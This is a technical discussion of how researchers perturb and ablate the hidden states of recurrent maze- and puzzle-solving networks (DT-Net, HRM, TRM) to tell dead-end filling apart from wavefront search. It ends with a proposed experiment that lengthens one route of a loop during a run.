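An undisturbed run shows only the states a network reaches by itself, and different procedures can agree on all of those. On an acyclic maze, for example, plain dead-end filling and its message-passing version end with the same answer. They differ only after an error closes a cell on the route, which never happens in an ordinary run. A researcher can cause such an error by changing the hidden state partway through and letting the network continue.

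Changing the hidden state also tests whether the network uses a piece of information. For example, a feature in DT-Net might be high at every dead end but have no effect on later iterations. Altering that feature would then leave the answer unchanged.

An altered hidden state may be unlike anything the network encountered in training, so the network may break down for reasons unrelated to how it solves mazes. Ren and Liu found that pushing the hidden state of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in an arbitrary direction typically made its behaviour unstable. A breakdown after an intervention is therefore hard to interpret. Recovery is more informative because it shows that the network has some way of getting back from the altered state.

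### Noise, zeros and another maze's state

Bansal and colleagues disturbed their networks in four ways on 13×13 mazes:

1. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the hidden state after the first iteration.
2. They set the whole hidden state to zero.
3. After 50 iterations, they replaced the hidden state with the one that the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze.
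4. After 50 iterations, they moved the goal in the input image two steps closer to the start and kept the hidden state.

The table gives the best accuracy for the first three tests, with the average number of iterations to a solution in brackets.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 87% (28) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 95% (17) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
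| Recurrent, recall | 100% (24) | 100% (36) | 96% (35) | 97% (34) |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 100% (22) | 100% (25) | 100% (22) | 100% (29) |

(The paper is inconsistent about when the zeros came. The main text and a plot put them after 50 iterations, when the network has already solved the maze, but the description of these figures puts them at the first iteration.)

Networks without recall failed all three tests, and two of those failures were inevitable. After a swap, a network without recall has no access to the first maze and can only continue solving the second. Setting the state to zero deletes its only copy of the maze, and a block without bias terms maps zeros to zeros. The network could have passed the noise test, but the noise evidently damaged its copy of the maze too much.

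Among the networks with recall, the progressive loss speeds up recovery. A network trained with it needs no more iterations from an all-zero state than from its usual initial state, which is a first projection of the maze image, whereas one trained without it needs about 50% more. This is plausible because the progressive loss trains the block to continue from many different states.

The network with both recall and the progressive loss takes 29 iterations to solve a maze when it starts from another maze's solution, compared with 22 from an all-zero state. The 29 must be counted from the swap, since the swap came after iteration 50. The block apparently has to undo the old answer before or while it builds the new one. With recall alone, the network takes about as long from either starting point, at 34 and 35 iterations.

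Networks with recall also corrected their answer in very few iterations after the goal moved, though the paper shows this only as an accuracy curve.

### What recovery rules out

The swap is the strongest of these tests against plain filling because the other maze's solution leaves most cells closed, including many that the new route needs, and plain filling can never reopen them. Setting the state to zeros is a less decisive test because an all-zero state might represent every cell as open, and filling would then start again.

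Moving the goal closer to the start gives no evidence against plain filling. The stretch between the new goal and the old one becomes a dead end, and filling has already closed any side branches along it. Filling would then close this stretch, starting at the old goal, and reach the right answer within about two rounds. Moving the goal into a closed side branch would be a harder test, because the network would have to reopen cells.

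On an acyclic maze, filling by messages and a wavefront that keeps recomputing its distances both recover from any initial state, so both pass all four tests. A network could also reset its state wherever that state conflicts with the maze, then run plain filling from there. Bansal and colleagues' results fit all three possibilities, so they show that the procedure corrects itself but not whether it compares routes. The same is true of Anil and colleagues' finding that their network withstood harmful initial states.

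Recovery times could reveal more than recovery rates. In a test on the running-parity task, Bansal and colleagues let networks solve a 48-bit string, then flipped one input bit after 50 iterations. Flipping a bit reverses every output bit from that position to the end, and recovery time fell linearly the closer the flipped bit was to the end. A correction that travels along the string at constant speed would produce this linear pattern. A method that combines the bits in a tree would need a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

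For mazes, the paper gives only average recovery times. Moving the goal by different distances and plotting recovery time against distance would show whether the correction travels along the corridors and, if so, how fast.

### Switching off parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

More detailed interventions exist for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has about 27 million weights and keeps a low-level and a high-level hidden state. Each segment has two cycles, and each cycle updates the low-level state twice and then the high-level state once. Every low-level update also receives the maze, so the model has a form of recall. It reads its answer from the high-level state.

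In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) ran the released Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) for its full 16 segments on 300 mazes from Maze-Hard. They counted every valid route, including ones longer than necessary. The model had a valid route for 24.7% of the mazes at the first recorded step and 88.7% after the first recurrent update, and the share then levelled off near 93%. Ren and Liu likewise found that if HRM doesn't solve a maze in its earliest segments, it usually never does.

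This seems too fast for signals that move from square to square, but speed alone doesn't show that HRM relies on long-distance connections. Each update passes through four layers, so a segment has 24 layers. If the first recorded step is the end of the first segment, as the numbering suggests, most routes are valid after 48 layers, although each is at least 110 steps long. But the cellular automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues, in which each square takes input only from its neighbours, settled after 42 updates on average on mazes from the same dataset.

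Rodrigues and Kang then changed each state separately. They set states to zero on 200 mazes, of which the undisturbed model solved 93.5%. They also swapped states between 250 pairs of mazes, with 92.0% solved before the swap. The table shows how much the share of valid routes fell, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Low-level state | High-level state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every segment | 8.5 | 32.5 |
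| Zero at one segment | 4.5 at most | 38.5 at the last segment |
| Another maze's state at one segment | 43 to 56 from segment 4 onward | Little effect until the last segment, then 26 |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that on mazes the low-level state carries the route during the run, while the high-level state matters most for the final output. On Sudoku they found the reverse, with the solution in the high-level state, so the names of the two states don't reliably indicate what they do.

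Setting the high-level state to zero at every segment reduced the share of correctly labelled squares by only 0.8 percentage points, but it reduced the share of valid routes by 32.5 points. Most of the 900 squares are walls or lie off the route, and a single wrong square can break a route.

Giving HRM a low-level state from another maze did far more damage than removing the low-level state. HRM could apparently rebuild a missing low-level state from the maze and the high-level state, but often could not replace one from another maze. A swap at segment 4 left 11 segments for recovery, yet performance still fell by at least 43 points. Feeding the maze in repeatedly therefore does not guarantee recovery, although the convolutional networks with recall recovered from their swaps almost every time.

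The two swaps test slightly different things. Bansal and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state, which left the network with a consistent solution to the wrong maze. Rodrigues and Kang replaced only one of two states, so the low-level state belonged to one maze and the high-level state to another. Swapping both states at once would be a fairer comparison. The convolutional networks also had easier mazes, with 49 cells and no loops.

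### Information that a network holds but may not use

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the maze or the route from the hidden state. At the last step, probes predicted whether a square was on the shortest route with about 99% accuracy and whether it was a dead end with about 97%. Someone looking for evidence of dead-end filling might cite the second figure.

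The interventions do not support that claim. For each probe, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction in the hidden state that the probe relied on, which did no more harm than removing random directions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the state into many separate features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid routes on 300 mazes by 3.0 percentage points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. The difference was not significant.

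The information about dead ends may be a copy of the maze's layout, since the probes decoded it at least as well at the first step. Some other probe scores are also less impressive than they look. For example, a probe on the low-level state predicted whether the final route was valid with 92.1% accuracy, but if about 93% of the routes were valid, always answering "valid" would be just as accurate.

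HRM may still use the information about dead ends despite the failed removals. It may store that information in several directions, so that removing one makes little difference. But the failed removals do show that finding this information in a hidden state is not evidence that the network solves mazes by closing dead ends.

### Errors that persist in the Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) also keeps two states, an answer state that holds the current answer and a reasoning state that never appears directly in the output. In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) used Sudoku and other pencil puzzles to test which state keeps a failed run from recovering. On 141 Sudoku puzzles that TRM had failed, continuing the run solved 74%. Repeatedly replacing the reasoning state with random values during the continued run also solved 74%, but replacing the answer state solved 89%.

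The reasoning state receives the puzzle at every update, and the network seems to recompute most of that state within one step. The answer state receives the puzzle only indirectly, so an error there lasts longer. Recall plays a similar role in the convolutional solvers. This explanation does not fully fit HRM on mazes, where a swap does lasting damage in the state that receives the maze directly.

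On Maze-Hard, changing the input helps TRM more than disturbing its state. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, report that TRM solved 91.6% of these mazes. Running it for much longer did not raise this share, even when they accepted any correct answer along the way. Adding noise to the state raised the share to 92.4%. They then wrote guesses into the maze, such as marking a square as part of the route, and restarted TRM from its usual initial state. This solved 99.1% of the mazes, or practically all of them when a program checked the answers.

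Much of that gain comes from making many attempts and selecting among them, so it is weak evidence about the procedure within a single run. But the same initial state can evidently lead to different outcomes when the input changes, much as the convolutional networks changed their answer when the goal moved.

### Built-in and learned locality

On mazes, HRM and TRM can pass information between opposite corners in a single layer, unlike the convolutional solvers. Both use attention, in which each square takes a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Any local behaviour in these models is therefore learned, whereas DT-Net's 3×3 filters impose it.

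*TACIT* (2026) describes a transformer that turns a picture of a maze into its solution. Attention permits the whole route to emerge at once, and in all 20 samples the beginning, middle and end appeared at the same time step.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how local HRM and TRM are on 50 mazes from Maze-Hard. They added noise to the hidden state at one position $v$ and recorded how much the state then changed at every position $u$. Their score is the share of the total change that falls within one step of $v$ along the route:

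$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \text{ within one step of } v} A(u, v)}{\sum_{u} A(u, v)},$$

where $A(u,v)$ is the size of the change at $u$. If the noise affected all positions equally, the score would be about 0.026.

| Where the noise went in and where they measured it | Score |
|---|---|
| HRM, within the high-level state | 0.373 |
| TRM, within the high-level state | 0.580 |
| TRM, within the low-level state | 0.032 |
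| TRM, high-level state to a later high-level state | 0.039 |

In Miyanishi and Morimura's account, high-level updates write information locally and repeated updates spread it more widely. In TRM the spread is almost complete, since the score from one high-level state to a later one is barely above chance. A convolutional solver could not affect positions beyond the fixed reach of its filters in that time.

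The high scores are weaker evidence of local propagation than they seem, because $v$ counts as within one step of itself. Each layer adds its result to the existing state, so noise tends to stay where it was put. A network whose squares never exchanged information would score a perfect 1. A test of propagation would have to exclude $v$ and compare the change at its immediate neighbours with the change farther away.

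The score also seems to cover only positions on the route. Its chance level of 0.026 matches three positions out of about 114, the average route length in Maze-Hard. If the score covers only the route, it does not measure effects in side branches, where dead-end filling mostly operates. Miyanishi and Morimura add that a low score can mean the signal is too diluted to measure rather than wide-reaching, and that the released models they compared differ in accuracy.

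A much smaller model readily learns a filling rule when its designers impose locality. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with only 18 weights, in which each square interacts only with the 3×3 window around it. The model starts with every open square switched on and changes one square at a time to lower a learned score. After 0.13 seconds of training, it solved every test maze in Maze-Unique, and its weights amount to a rule for closing dead ends. Hoover and colleagues also retrained the attention models on this dataset. TRM averaged 92% and HRM 40%, with large differences between training runs.

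Maze-Unique has no loops, however, and Hoover and colleagues warn against using such easy benchmarks to judge more ambitious methods. The result makes it more plausible that DT-Net's filters would learn filling, but it is not evidence about what HRM or TRM learned, since neither has the 3×3 restriction.

### Lengthening one of two routes during a run

None of these interventions changes which of two routes is shorter, which is the change that would best separate filling from search. Here is one way to do it. Take a maze in which two routes lead round a loop from start to goal, one of 10 steps and the other of 14, and let the network settle on an answer. Then edit the shorter side in the input image while keeping the hidden state:

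```
before        after

c   d         c — d
|   |         |   |
a — b         a   b
```

The edit closes the passage between a and b and opens one between c and d, so the number of openings stays the same. This replaces one step with three, so the side grows from 10 steps to 12, still shorter than the other side's 14. If the side corridors above a and b are three cells long instead of one, the same kind of edit replaces one step with seven. The side then has 16 steps, which makes it longer than the other side.

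| Procedure | Before the edit | Edited side now 12 steps | Edited side now 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filling | Both sides | Other side only | Other side only |
| Filling by messages | Both sides | Both sides | Both sides |
| Wavefront with trace back | Edited side only | Edited side only | Other side only |

The smaller edit is an essential control because plain filling would give the right answer after the larger edit only because it has already closed c and d and cannot reopen them, so the edited side is cut and disappears. Only the wavefront gives the right answer after both edits. DT-Net would presumably keep both sides throughout, so networks trained on mazes with loops are more interesting candidates, such as the retrained networks of Knutson and colleagues and the automaton that Etcheverry and colleagues trained on Maze-Hard.

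A second version of the experiment changes only the hidden state. The network runs on the original maze and on the maze with the 16-step side until both runs settle. The experimenter then copies the hidden state from the second run into the first, but only for the cells between the edit and the junction near the goal where the two sides meet. If those cells store a length, the output should switch to the other side for a while, then switch back as the correct lengths reach those cells. A network that only fills dead ends stores no lengths, so its output should keep both sides.

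Varying the distance between the edit and the junction would also be useful. In a convolutional solver, information about the edit has to cross the squares in between, so the switch should come later when the edit is farther away. HRM and TRM could respond immediately at any distance. If their delay still grew with distance, that would be good evidence that they had learned to propagate information locally.
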